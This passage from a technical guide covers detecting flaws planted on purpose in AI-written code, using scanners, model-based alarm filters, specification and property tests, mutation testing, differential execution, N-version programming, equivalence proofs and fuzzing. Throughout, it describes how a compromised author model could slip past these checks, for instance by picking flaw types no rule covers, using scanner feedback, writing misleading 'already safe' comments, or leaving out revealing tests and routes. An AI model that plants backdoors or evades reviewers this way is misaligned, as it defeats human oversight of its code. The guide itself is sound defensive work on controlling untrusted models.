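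As far as anyone knows, the flaws in the AI-written programs were accidental. None of these studies measured how often a scanner catches a flaw designed to evade it. Scanners probably catch such flaws less often than the studies' detection rates suggest, because an author trying to evade a scanner has a reason to choose a kind of flaw that its rules don't cover.

### Filtering alarms with a language model

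Most alarms from rule-based scanners are false, so several groups give a language model each alarm with the surrounding code and discard the alarms it classifies as false. This task is narrower than reviewing the code freely. Filtering can make the scanner's output more useful, but it can't find problems the scanner missed, and it may discard real ones.

Ameen and colleagues applied such a filter to Semgrep's alarms on the OWASP Benchmark. It cut false alarms from 560 to 64 and raised precision from 69.5% to 95.1%. It also discarded 40 of the 1,273 correct alarms, which lowered the detection rate from 90.0% to 87.1%. Thirty-three of those 40 concerned one type of flaw, the trust boundary violation, in which a program mixes untrusted data with data it treats as trustworthy. Whether such mixing is wrong depends on the program's design and security policy. Flaw B also depends on a policy, so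 a filter without the team's written rules might well dismiss an alarm about it.

False alarms are harder to filter out in real company code. Du and colleagues tested filters on the Tencent alarms, 105 of which concerned real bugs. The best method combined a language model with an analysis of the conditions under which the program could reach the suspect line. Depending on the model, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs. Asking a model about each alarm without this analysis was worse in most respects, removing at most 52% of the false alarms and keeping 62% to 84% of the real bugs. All the bugs were of three ordinary types, such as division by zero.

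If a scanner finds 50% of the flaws and a filter keeps 80% of its correct alarms, together they catch 40% of the flaws (0.5 × 0.8). A filter's performance can also vary widely between codebases. Iranmanesh and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used to filter CodeQL alarms, had an F1 score of 0.910 on the OWASP Benchmark but only 0.372 on alarms from seven real projects. GPT-5 scored 0.955 on the same projects. Newer models may do better, but a team should test any filter on its own past alarms before relying on it.

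Planted flaws are harder to filter correctly because the model that planted them also wrote the code and comments that the filter reads. The filter should not close an alarm just because a comment describes a value as already safe. It is safer to use the filter to rank alarms than to delete them, and to have a person check a random sample of the lowest-ranked ones. Alarms from the team's own access rules can skip the filter, since there should be few of them. If the filter crashes or gives an unreadable answer, the alarm should stay open, as it does in the system Ameen and colleagues built.

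### What a clean scan is worth

The value of a clean scan depends on the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. Take the odds of a flaw, meaning the number of flawed changes divided by the number of clean ones. Among changes that pass, the odds are the original odds multiplied by

(1 − d) / (1 − f).

For the earlier example check, with a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this is about a quarter. If d and f are equal, it is 1, and a pass carries no information.

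The counts in the Java study and in the work of Lunghi and colleagues make it possible to calculate what a clean scan was worth in practice. The last three rows are for working programs by one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash:

| Programs | Insecure before the scan | Insecure among those with no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Benchmark, artificial Java | 52% | 16% |
| Python tasks chosen because scanners flag their solutions | 46% | 27% |
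| Python tasks based on common weaknesses | 62% | 61% |
| Python web services attacked with real exploits | 41% | 42% |

The scan made almost no difference in the last two rows. On the web services, the most common alarm was about a network setting that the task required, so many of the flagged programs were no less secure than the others. The second row is imprecise because it includes only 22 programs without an alarm.

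A clean scan can be even weaker evidence that code is secure if the model that wrote it has seen the scanner's alarms. Lunghi and colleagues tried several ways of passing alarms to a model so that it could improve its code. On the tasks chosen because scanners flag their solutions, working programs that raised no alarms became significantly more common in all 12 comparisons with code written without this feedback. Working programs that were also secure became significantly more common in only 2. The second figure is less certain because an AI judge assessed security, and the two human experts who checked its work often disagreed with each other. The models were not told to hide anything, but a model trying to hide a flaw could use the same feedback to tell when the scanner no longer flagged it.

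If an author plants a flaw and makes sure that no rule applies to it, the detection rate for that flaw is zero. The expression above is then at least 1, so a clean scan is no evidence that the flaw is absent. The scan still forces such an author to avoid every form of the flaw that the rules cover, and it catches authors who don't.

A reviewer learns more from a clean result when the rule looks for a specific flaw. If the ownership rule for invoices reports nothing, the reviewer knows that no scanned function matches the pattern it describes, in which code loads an invoice and sends it without checking ownership. The reviewer can't conclude anything that specific when a general rule set reports "No issues found." The reviewer should therefore record which rules ran and on which files.

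The independent owner of the tests and build files should also control the scanner's settings, since anyone who can edit them can switch rules off. Many scanners skip lines marked with a certain comment, so the final scan should ignore such comments or list each one for review. The author model can use the public rules while it works, which removes some ordinary mistakes with little effort. The team's own rules are better hidden from the model and run only on the finished change. If one of these rules flags something, a person should look at the code before the model can rewrite it.

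## Generating tests that the author model did not write

Unlike a scanner, which reads code, a test runs the code on an input and fails if the result differs from an expected answer. An AI model can write hundreds of tests in minutes, but a test exposes a flaw only if its input triggers the flaw and its expected answer is right. An expected answer taken from flawed code will usually be wrong.

### Where the expected answer comes from

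A test generator can run or read the code and record what it does, producing a regression test. Regression tests are good at revealing later changes in behaviour, but one generated from the invoice service's code would record flaw C as correct. A generator can also work from the specification, the written rules for what the program must do. A test based on the rule about the daily limit fails on the flawed program.

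In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) compared tests that models wrote with and without faulty code in the session. They had five language models solve short Python exercises and kept the solutions that gave wrong answers, excluding those that failed more than half of the exercise's own tests as too easy to catch. The same models then wrote tests. A flaw counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. Tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone detected 25% of the flaws, compared with about 14% for tests written in a session that already contained the faulty code.

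Giving a model both the description and the code was only about two percentage points better than giving it the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not close the gap. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, did not explain the difference either. In many cases, tests based on the description triggered the flaws less often than the other tests but detected more of them, which suggests that their expected answers were more often right. They still missed three quarters of the flaws, even though the exercises were much simpler than real programs.

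Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, found the same problem in real projects. They put small artificial faults into code from 145 pull requests to three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), and kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed but another test could detect. They then showed the faulty code to a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote tests for it. Between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and would fail once somebody fixed it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. In one case the fault reversed a check in SciPy, so an ordinary call produced an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

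Part of the cause is that many test generators repair or discard any test that fails on the current code. Charoosaei and colleagues found fault-revealing tests only because they kept tests that still failed after up to six attempts. But by their counts, only 11% to 14% of the tests that failed on the faulty code had found the fault. The rest failed on the correct code too, so a person has to compare each failure with the specification to decide whether the test or the code is wrong.

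If there is no specification, a model can describe what the code is meant to do, and a second request can turn the description into tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, tried this on real bugs in Java projects. One buggy method compared two pieces of text and wrongly reported a difference if the program stored them as different types. A model that was given the code wrote a test that required this result, but it wrote a test that exposed the bug when it was given only a description of the method. Across the study, this approach produced more tests that found bugs and fewer that confirmed them, but the second request had to leave out the code entirely. For planted flaws, this is a weaker option than working from a specification, because the description still comes from the suspect code. A description of the print route might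 well omit ownership.

Models don't always base their tests on the code they are given. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, altered small public programs and asked eight models to write new tests for the altered versions. Of the 23,977 tests that failed on those versions, more than 99% passed on the originals, which the models had probably seen in training. Tests based on remembered code could help expose a flaw planted in a standard algorithm, but a model can't have learned the private rules of a company's invoice service in training.

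The test writer should therefore see the rules and the names and parameters of the functions, but not the code inside them. The writer should be a person or a trusted model, meaning a model judged unlikely to help the author model hide flaws. Using a fresh session of the author model is enough to avoid copying an accidental mistake, but a model that planted a flaw on purpose could leave out the test that would expose it.

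### Examples and boundary values

The simplest way to test a rule is to write examples of it. These two tests are based on the rules about ownership and the daily limit:

```python
def test_printing_someone_elses_invoice():
    anna, ben = new_customer(), new_customer()
    invoice = new_invoice(owner=anna)
    assert refused(download_for_printing(ben, invoice.id))

def test_daily_limit():
    anna = new_customer()
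    invoice = new_invoice(owner=anna)
    for _ in range(100):
        assert not refused(download_invoice(anna, invoice.id))
    assert refused(download_invoice(anna, invoice.id))
```

The tester supplies the helper functions, such as `new_customer`. A test fails if the condition after `assert` is false. The first test fails on the sample program because Ben gets Anna's invoice, which reveals flaw B. The ownership rule applies to every route, so each route needs a test like this. The tester should get the list of routes from the running service, since the author model might leave one out of its documentation.

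The second test uses boundary values, which are the values at a limit and just either side of it. It fails on its last line and reveals flaw C. A less careful test might make 150 attempts and check that the service refuses the next one, but the flawed program would pass it. The daily limit also has a boundary at midnight, when the count should reset to zero. To test that, the tester needs to be able to set the program's clock.

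A model can write such tests from plain-language requirements, but not reliably. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) had five models produce expected answers for ten real Java bugs from a written requirement, without seeing the code. The answers agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program, but accuracy varied widely between models and bugs. Someone who knows the requirements should therefore review the expected answers before relying on them.

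### Property-based testing

Examples cover only the cases that somebody thought of. In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that must hold for all valid inputs, and a library searches for an input that breaks it. If f is the program and P is the rule, or property, the claim is that P(x, f(x)) is true for every valid input x. For the ownership rule, a test with Hypothesis, a Python library, could look like this:

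```python
@given(route=sampled_from(ALL_ROUTES),
       owner=sampled_from(CUSTOMERS),
       visitor=sampled_from(CUSTOMERS))
def test_only_the_owner_gets_an_invoice(route, owner, visitor):
    invoice = new_invoice(owner=owner)
    if visitor != owner:
        assert refused(route(visitor, invoice.id))
```

The lines after `@given` describe the inputs. Hypothesis draws 100 of them by default and runs the test on each. With two routes and five test customers, all equally likely, 40% of the draws would be attempts to print somebody else's invoice, so the test would almost certainly find flaw B. After a failure, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that still fails and reports that one, which makes the cause easier to see.

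It is often enough to test a property that the code must satisfy, without knowing the exact output for each input. For example, decoding an encoded message must give back the original, or certain pairs of different inputs must give the same result. But a property can be too weak. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function whose output must be in order. A function that loses some of the numbers still passes, so the test also has to check that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input.

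Finding good properties takes time and knowledge of the program, so researchers have tried giving the job to AI agents. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Opus 4.1 in an agent that reads a Python module, proposes properties, writes and runs the tests, and reports failures that it classifies as real bugs. The agent produced 984 reports on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, chosen at random from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. They judged 56% of these to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later ranking, 18 were valid. Each valid bug cost about $10 to find.

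One of the bugs was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. A function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did, and the maintainers accepted a fix. The 56% figure is less certain than it looks, because the two reviewers often disagreed before discussing the reports and were not experts on most of the packages. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the model.

Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that included databases and compilers. Of 30 random test failures, 9 were real bugs. In a larger search, an AI model filtered the failures, and the researchers read every remaining candidate before reporting it. They reported 180 bugs, and by the time of writing the maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3. Others had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. Of the 180, 24 were crashes, hangs or unhandled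 errors. The rest were wrong results, which a tester who watched only for crashes would have missed.

These bugs were presumably accidental, and the agent may do worse against an author that is hiding something. The agent drew 78% of its properties from documentation and another 14% from code. In an AI-written change, the author model may have written both, so the agent should get the team's rules instead. The agent also revises tests when it decides a failure is a false alarm. In one PyTorch case, it reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that had caused the failure. A reviewer should therefore keep a log of every failure as well as the final tests.

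### The odds of hitting a rare trigger

The rule that flaw A breaks is also easy to state as a property: `log_in` refuses every password except the customer's own. A test of this property has the right expected answer, but it finds the flaw only if it happens to try the password "winter-owl-42".

If a fraction p of all inputs triggers a flaw, the probability that n independent random tests include at least one of them is

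1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Inputs that trigger the flaw | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 65,536 (one 16-bit value) | 0.15% | 1.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 4.3 billion (one 32-bit value) | 0.000002% | 0.00002% | 0.02% |

If a program takes a branch on 1 input in 1,000, a thousand random tests will miss that branch 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 3,000 tests. If the branch requires a secret 32-bit value, a 95% chance takes about 13 billion tests, or five months at 1,000 tests a second. The password in flaw A is one of about 2 × 10²⁰ strings of 13 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, and trying all of them at a million a second would take almost eight million years. Specification tests therefore catch flaws B and C but miss flaw A.

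Accidental bugs can also depend on rare inputs. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) examined bugs that model-written tests missed even though the tests ran properly. In about 75% of cases, the tests lacked the specific input needed to trigger the bug.

The formula assumes that the tests sample from all possible triggers, including conditions outside the input such as the system clock. Fuzzing can improve the odds of hitting some triggers by steering inputs towards code that earlier tests have not reached.

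Even tests that miss flaw A can help a reviewer find it. A coverage tool lists the lines that no test ran, and here it would include `return find_user(name)`, the line just below the password comparison. If the tests cover every rule and a line still hasn't run, someone should explain what it is for. In a large program, the list will also contain a lot of harmless error handling. A hidden path can also share a line with code that the tests ran, in which case the list won't show it.

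### Mutation testing

Coverage shows which lines the tests ran, but not whether the tests would fail if those lines were wrong. Mutation testing measures this by making small changes to the program and running the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. Typical changes replace `>` with `>=`, "and" with "or", or one number with another. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails and survives if all tests pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding mutants that behave exactly like the original program.

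Suppose that `send` is correct and refuses a download when the count is `>= DAILY_LIMIT`. A loose test checks that the first download works and the 151st attempt fails. The strict test is `test_daily_limit` from above. Both run every line of `send`, but they give different results:

| Change to the correct program | Loose test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` (flaw C) | survives | killed |
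| the limit becomes 101 | survives | killed |
| `>=` becomes `<` | killed | killed |
| `record_download(user)` removed | killed | killed |
| `>=` becomes `==` | survives | survives |

The last mutant behaves like the original as long as requests arrive one at a time, because the count never goes above 100. The score leaves out equivalent mutants like this one, so the loose test scores 2 / 4, or 50%, and the strict test scores 100%. No tool can recognise all equivalent mutants, so in practice scores are approximate.

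Tests in well-known projects often miss many mutants. In the three projects that Charoosaei and colleagues studied, the existing tests killed 58.6% of mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. These figures come only from code in and around pull requests that the tests didn't fully cover, so they may understate how well the tests perform across each project. For 17,538 of the mutants that passed the project's own tests, a language model then wrote a test that could distinguish the mutant from the original.

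Mutation testing can mislead if the code is already flawed. Suppose a test copied from the flawed invoice service requires the 101st download to succeed. Changing `>` to `>=` would repair the program, but the copied test would then fail, so the tool would count the repair as a killed mutant and raise the score. Mutation testing also needs tests that pass on the unaltered code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, point out that this excludes the tests that expose an existing bug. They also found that coverage is an unreliable measure of how well tests detect bugs when the code might be buggy.

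A team should therefore run the specification tests first, deal with the failures and only then measure the mutation score. Each surviving mutant that isn't equivalent is a change somebody could make without any test failing, so a new test would be useful there. But the usual mutations alter existing code and don't add secret branches, so even a perfect score gives little information about backdoors like flaw A.

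### What a pass or a failure proves

Public benchmarks of AI coding ability also show how unreliable test results can be. Their developers have long tried to make them harder to pass with wrong code. HumanEval+, one of the benchmarks Konstantinou and colleagues used, has the same 164 exercises as the older HumanEval but many more tests for each.

Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench gives an AI agent a real code repository and a description of a problem, and hidden tests decide whether the agent's change solves it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, out of 500 in a version that people had already checked. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82) had tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up 16% of the whole set, and the audit did not cover the other 362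 tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmers had chosen, which the task description didn't give.

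A team can make the same mistake with its own tests. If a test for the invoice service requires the exact words "daily limit reached", it will fail on a correct program that words the message differently. Too many false failures make it easier for the team to dismiss a real one. The test should check only that the service refuses the download, because that is all the rule requires.

A model can also pass tests without solving the problem. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A team should therefore hide its specification tests from the author model until the model has handed over the finished code.

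## Comparing the code with other implementations

The expected answer for a test can also come from another program that does the same job. In differential execution, an inspector runs two or more such programs on the same inputs and investigates any differences in their behaviour. The inspector doesn't have to work out the right answers beforehand, so one comparison can cover thousands of inputs. But a difference doesn't show which program is wrong, if any is, and a flaw they share produces no difference.

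### How differential execution works

Call the program under inspection the candidate and the other one the reference. For the invoice service, the procedure has six steps:

1. Obtain a reference. It must do the same job as the candidate, and the author model should not be able to edit it.

2. Choose the inputs. Recorded customer requests (without personal data), boundary values and random requests are all useful. Whether the service refuses a download depends on earlier downloads, so an input here is a whole day's sequence of requests.

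3. Run both programs in isolation. Each gets its own copy of the same database, a clock set to the same time and no network access. If they shared a database, downloads through the reference would count towards the candidate's limit and cause false disagreements.

4. Normalise the outputs, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as random request numbers or the order of an unsorted list. This step can also hide a flaw. If the inspector rounds all amounts to whole euros, the comparison will miss a candidate that gets every invoice wrong by a few cents.

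5. Compare the outputs and the side effects, such as database changes, new files and attempts to open a network connection. A candidate that sent the right invoice but didn't record the download would look correct on any single request if the inspector checked only the output.

6. Investigate each disagreement. Repeat the run to rule out chance, shorten the input as far as possible and check both answers against the written rules. Either program may be wrong. If the rules don't cover the case, somebody has to decide what should happen and write it down.

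The core of the procedure is a short loop, in which `run` returns every response and everything that the program changed:

```python
for requests in input_sequences:
    new = run(candidate, requests, database=copy(start), clock=NOON)
    ref = run(reference, requests, database=copy(start), clock=NOON)
    if normalise(new) != normalise(ref):
        report(requests, new, ref)
```

### Choosing the reference

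If a change should leave the program's behaviour alone, for example because it only makes the program faster, the previous version is the obvious reference. It already exists, and every difference in behaviour needs an explanation. If the change should alter some behaviour, the inspector has to separate the intended differences from the others. New features can't be checked this way because the previous version has nothing to compare them with, so the comparison would miss flaw B if the print route were new. It also misses flaws that were already in the previous version. If flaw C was one of them, both versions would send the 101st invoice.

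A trusted model can write a reference from the team's rules without seeing the candidate. This reference can cover new features, and it would reveal flaw B as soon as one customer requested another customer's invoice through the print route. It runs only in tests, so it can be slow and simple, which makes it easier for a person to check. For example, it could search the whole download log at every request instead of keeping a count of downloads. But trusted models are often weaker, so their versions may contain more mistakes, and each false disagreement takes time to investigate.

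The inspector can also ask models from different companies to write a version each. Suppose that a customer requests 101 downloads in one day, and that the inspector compares the candidate with a trusted model's version and a third version by another company's model:

| Download request | Completed before it | Candidate | Trusted model's version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th | 98 | sends | sends | sends |
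| 100th | 99 | sends | sends | sends |
| 101st | 100 | sends | refuses | refuses |

The versions disagree only on the 101st request, because the candidate also refuses every request from the 102nd onwards. The comparison covers every response in the sequence, so the inspector didn't have to know where to look. But boundary errors are common accidents. If the third model had made the same one, two of the three versions would have sent the invoice, and a majority vote would have picked the wrong answer. So the inspector should use the written rule to decide which version is right.

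Such a comparison would almost certainly miss flaw A, because the versions differ only on the password "winter-owl-42", which random logins are very unlikely to include. Adding more reference versions doesn't help, because the inputs still don't reach the hidden branch. Adding every fixed string in the candidate's code to the inputs would expose flaw A as it is written here.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

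Engineers were using N-version programming to make software more reliable long before AI models could write code. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two of them fail on only about 3 inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all had the same specification and 15 worked examples, and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each version then had to pass 200 random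 tests, which were different for each version so that they would not filter out shared mistakes.

The researchers ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each version's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. They had given every programmer the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because in an earlier experiment harmless rounding differences had looked like failures. Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

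If version i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If versions fail independently, the probability P₁ that exactly one fails on an input is the sum of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over all versions, where pᵢ is the failure rate of version i and P₀ is the probability that none fail. The probability that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 127 such inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson found 1,255, roughly ten times as many. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

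Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not always true at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that the versions had not been tested enough, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They said a stricter method would have removed most of the faults before the final tests, and that their own experiments had given different results.

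*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written by Knight and Leveson around 1990, answered these points. Their versions had failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than the critics had published for their own programs, although one of the critics' experiments may have used harder inputs. The critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA experiment with 20 versions, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected independence. All of these experiments relied on students, but in Knight and Leveson's, a program by a participant with over ten years of professional experience failed on some of the same inputs as a program by a student with none.

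The reply is convincing on independence, which is all that Knight and Leveson claimed to have disproved. They accepted that their programs were small and that the result might not hold for other problems. They claimed that calculations which assume independence may be too optimistic, not that N-version programming is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

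### The same experiment with AI models

AI models make it easy to produce extra versions, so researchers have used them to repeat the experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

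Using different companies' agents did not prevent shared failures. The 21 faulty versions form 158 pairs from different agents, and in 87 of those pairs both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Many versions made the same geometry error. The specification concerned the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Some of the other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

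Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three versions and counted the inputs on which at least two of the three failed. The average was 131, compared with 387 for a single version, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. These figures come from one specification and one program per combination. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions in training.

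Neither experiment tested planted flaws, and the faults in both were presumably accidental. A planted flaw should be easier to expose by comparison than a shared misunderstanding, because an independent model is unlikely to plant the same one. This advantage shrinks if the flaw imitates a common mistake or if the models learned from the same poisoned data. Agreement between versions is weakest as evidence on the difficult or unclear parts of a specification, so the inspector should work out some expected answers for those parts by hand.

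### Looking for a compromised model

Other models may be able to reveal that the model writing the code is compromised. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) compares a compromised model with Thompson's corrupted compiler and notes that nobody can yet reliably find the hidden behaviour by inspecting the model's internal numbers. The paper proposes having several independently trained models answer the same request, then measuring how natural each answer is according to the other models.

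A language model writes text in small units called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. For a program c with tokens w₁ to wₙ, the proposal calculates how likely another model M finds the code on average:

L(c, M) = (1 / n) × Σ log P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, M).

It then averages L over all the other models and keeps the program with the highest average. The idea is that honest models would assign a low probability to code with a malicious addition, so that code would lose to a cleaner answer.

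McDanel reports no experiment, so this is only an argument. It assumes that the models don't all share the same hidden flaw, and that the malicious part makes up a fairly large share of the code. The second assumption is a serious problem for subtle flaws. In a program of 300 tokens, one token whose log probability is 6 lower than expected lowers the average by only 0.02. Flaw C is a single ordinary operator, and flaw B consists of missing lines.

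The method also never runs the code. Wheeler's test for compilers ends by checking whether two files are identical, but that check wouldn't work here because two honest models rarely write identical code. Running the models' programs on the same inputs would compare them more directly.

### Differences between patches that pass the same tests

Programs that pass the same tests often behave differently. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compared 877 patches (sets of code changes to fix a problem) from three AI coding tools with the patches that the projects' own developers had written for the same problems. All 877 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the benchmark.

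The tool PatchDiff gives a language model both patches and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps only tests that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other. This removes many tests with random results.

PatchDiff found different behaviour in 29.6% of the patches. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, mostly because the problem description didn't cover the point where the two patches differed. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 had passed all the developers' existing tests, including those that the benchmark doesn't run.

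One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that sometimes rejected valid points with an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the faulty check. The AI tool's patch switched the check off in the mode where the error occurred, so SymPy accepted invalid points as well. Flaw B is also dangerous because of a missing check, although the mistake in the SymPy patch was presumably accidental. Eight of the 22 wrong patches were faulty because they added behaviour that the developers' patch didn't have, which is another reason to ask for changes with a single purpose.

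The coding tools and the small model that wrote the tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so current rates may be different. An inspector also rarely has a finished human patch to compare with. Even with one, a difference doesn't prove a flaw, because a valid alternative can be wrongly rejected for not matching the reference (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*). They consider a difference strong evidence only if the program has to handle the input that reveals it and the requirements determine the right answer.

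A team can count the false alarms its comparison produces by running it on several versions it knows are correct. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates tests in a similar way, checking each set of tests against a group of correct patches and a group of incorrect ones.

### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

When a program is ported to another language, the old version can serve as a reference because the new one should behave the same way. In May 2026 the developers of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, replaced about 535,000 lines of Zig with Rust. Claude models wrote the Rust code in 11 days. The main account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026). He was not a neutral observer, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

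Bun's existing test suite provided the main evidence that the Rust version was equivalent to the Zig original. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, the suite had over 60,000 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. The new version passed on all six platforms before the merge, and Sumner reports that no test was skipped or deleted. Separate instances of Claude also reviewed the code, and Sumner read much of it next to the Zig original. He doesn't describe proving that the two versions are equivalent or systematically running both on the same inputs.

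The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that updated a list was inside an assertion, a check that programmers use during development. The Zig version ran that line in every build, but Rust removed it from release builds. The feature therefore worked in development builds but broke in the release build that users get, so a comparison should always use the release build.

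In another case, the old version ignored a stray byte at the end of certain texts, while the new one crashed. Running both on such a text would have shown the difference. A third regression lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the new limit. As with flaw C, a comparison would have found this only if the inputs exceeded the new limit.

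The old version also had bugs. Sumner lists 128 in the last Zig release that the new version fixes. A full comparison could report each fix as a difference, and somebody would have to recognise it as an improvement.

### Proving that two programs are equivalent

Differential execution only samples the possible inputs, but for some small functions an inspector can test them all. At a million runs per second, testing a function on every 32-bit number takes 72 minutes. Testing every pair of inputs to a function that takes two such numbers would take more than 580,000 years.

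For larger sets of inputs, the inspector can use a solver, a program that finds values that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that none exist. The inspector translates both functions into formulas and uses the solver to search for an input on which their results differ. This works best for short functions with few or no loops and no outside data. No method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, for the same reason that a perfect backdoor checker is impossible.

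Flaw C is simple enough to check by hand. Let n be the number of downloads a customer has completed today. The candidate refuses the next download if n > 100. Suppose the reference counts the new request too and refuses if n + 1 > 100. The two disagree only when n = 100, which a solver would report as a counterexample. Once somebody corrects the candidate to n ≥ 100, no counterexample remains, because n + 1 > 100 is the same as n ≥ 100 for whole numbers. This holds for every n, whereas the table of three versions covered only three values.

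A solver can also find flaw A without guessing the password. The inspector compares the candidate's `log_in` with a version that only calls `check_password`, and treats `check_password` as the same unknown function in both. The two versions differ if the password is "winter-owl-42" and `check_password` would reject it. The solver gets that string from the condition in the code, so it can find the difference however rare the trigger is.

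Such proofs are practical for permission checks, limits and payment calculations, but rarely for a whole service. A proof covers only what its specification states. If the specification covers only a function's return values, the proof would still hold even if the function also sent a copy of every invoice to a stranger. If a proof shows that the candidate matches the old version, any old flaw within the proof's scope is still there. A proof that the service follows the team's rules would not exclude flaw B if no rule mentioned who owns an invoice. The formulas must also describe the program that customers run. In Bun's case, a proof about the development build would have missed the line that disappeared from the release build.

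## Searching for hidden triggers with fuzzing

Fuzzing automatically tests a program on a very large number of generated inputs. Modern fuzzers use the results of earlier runs to choose later inputs, so they can reach some hidden branches, like the one in flaw A, that random tests and comparisons between programs would almost certainly miss.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches. A common unit is the edge, a step from one block of code to the next. AFL++ is a widely used free fuzzer, and AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* describes a loop that, slightly simplified, goes as follows:

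1. Load some starting inputs, called seeds, into a queue. For a program that reads images, these could be a few small image files.
2. Take the next input from the queue and make many altered copies of it, for example by flipping bits, deleting pieces or joining it to another input.
3. Run the program on each copy.
4. If a copy reaches an edge that no earlier input reached, add it to the queue. Otherwise discard it.
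5. Go back to step 2.

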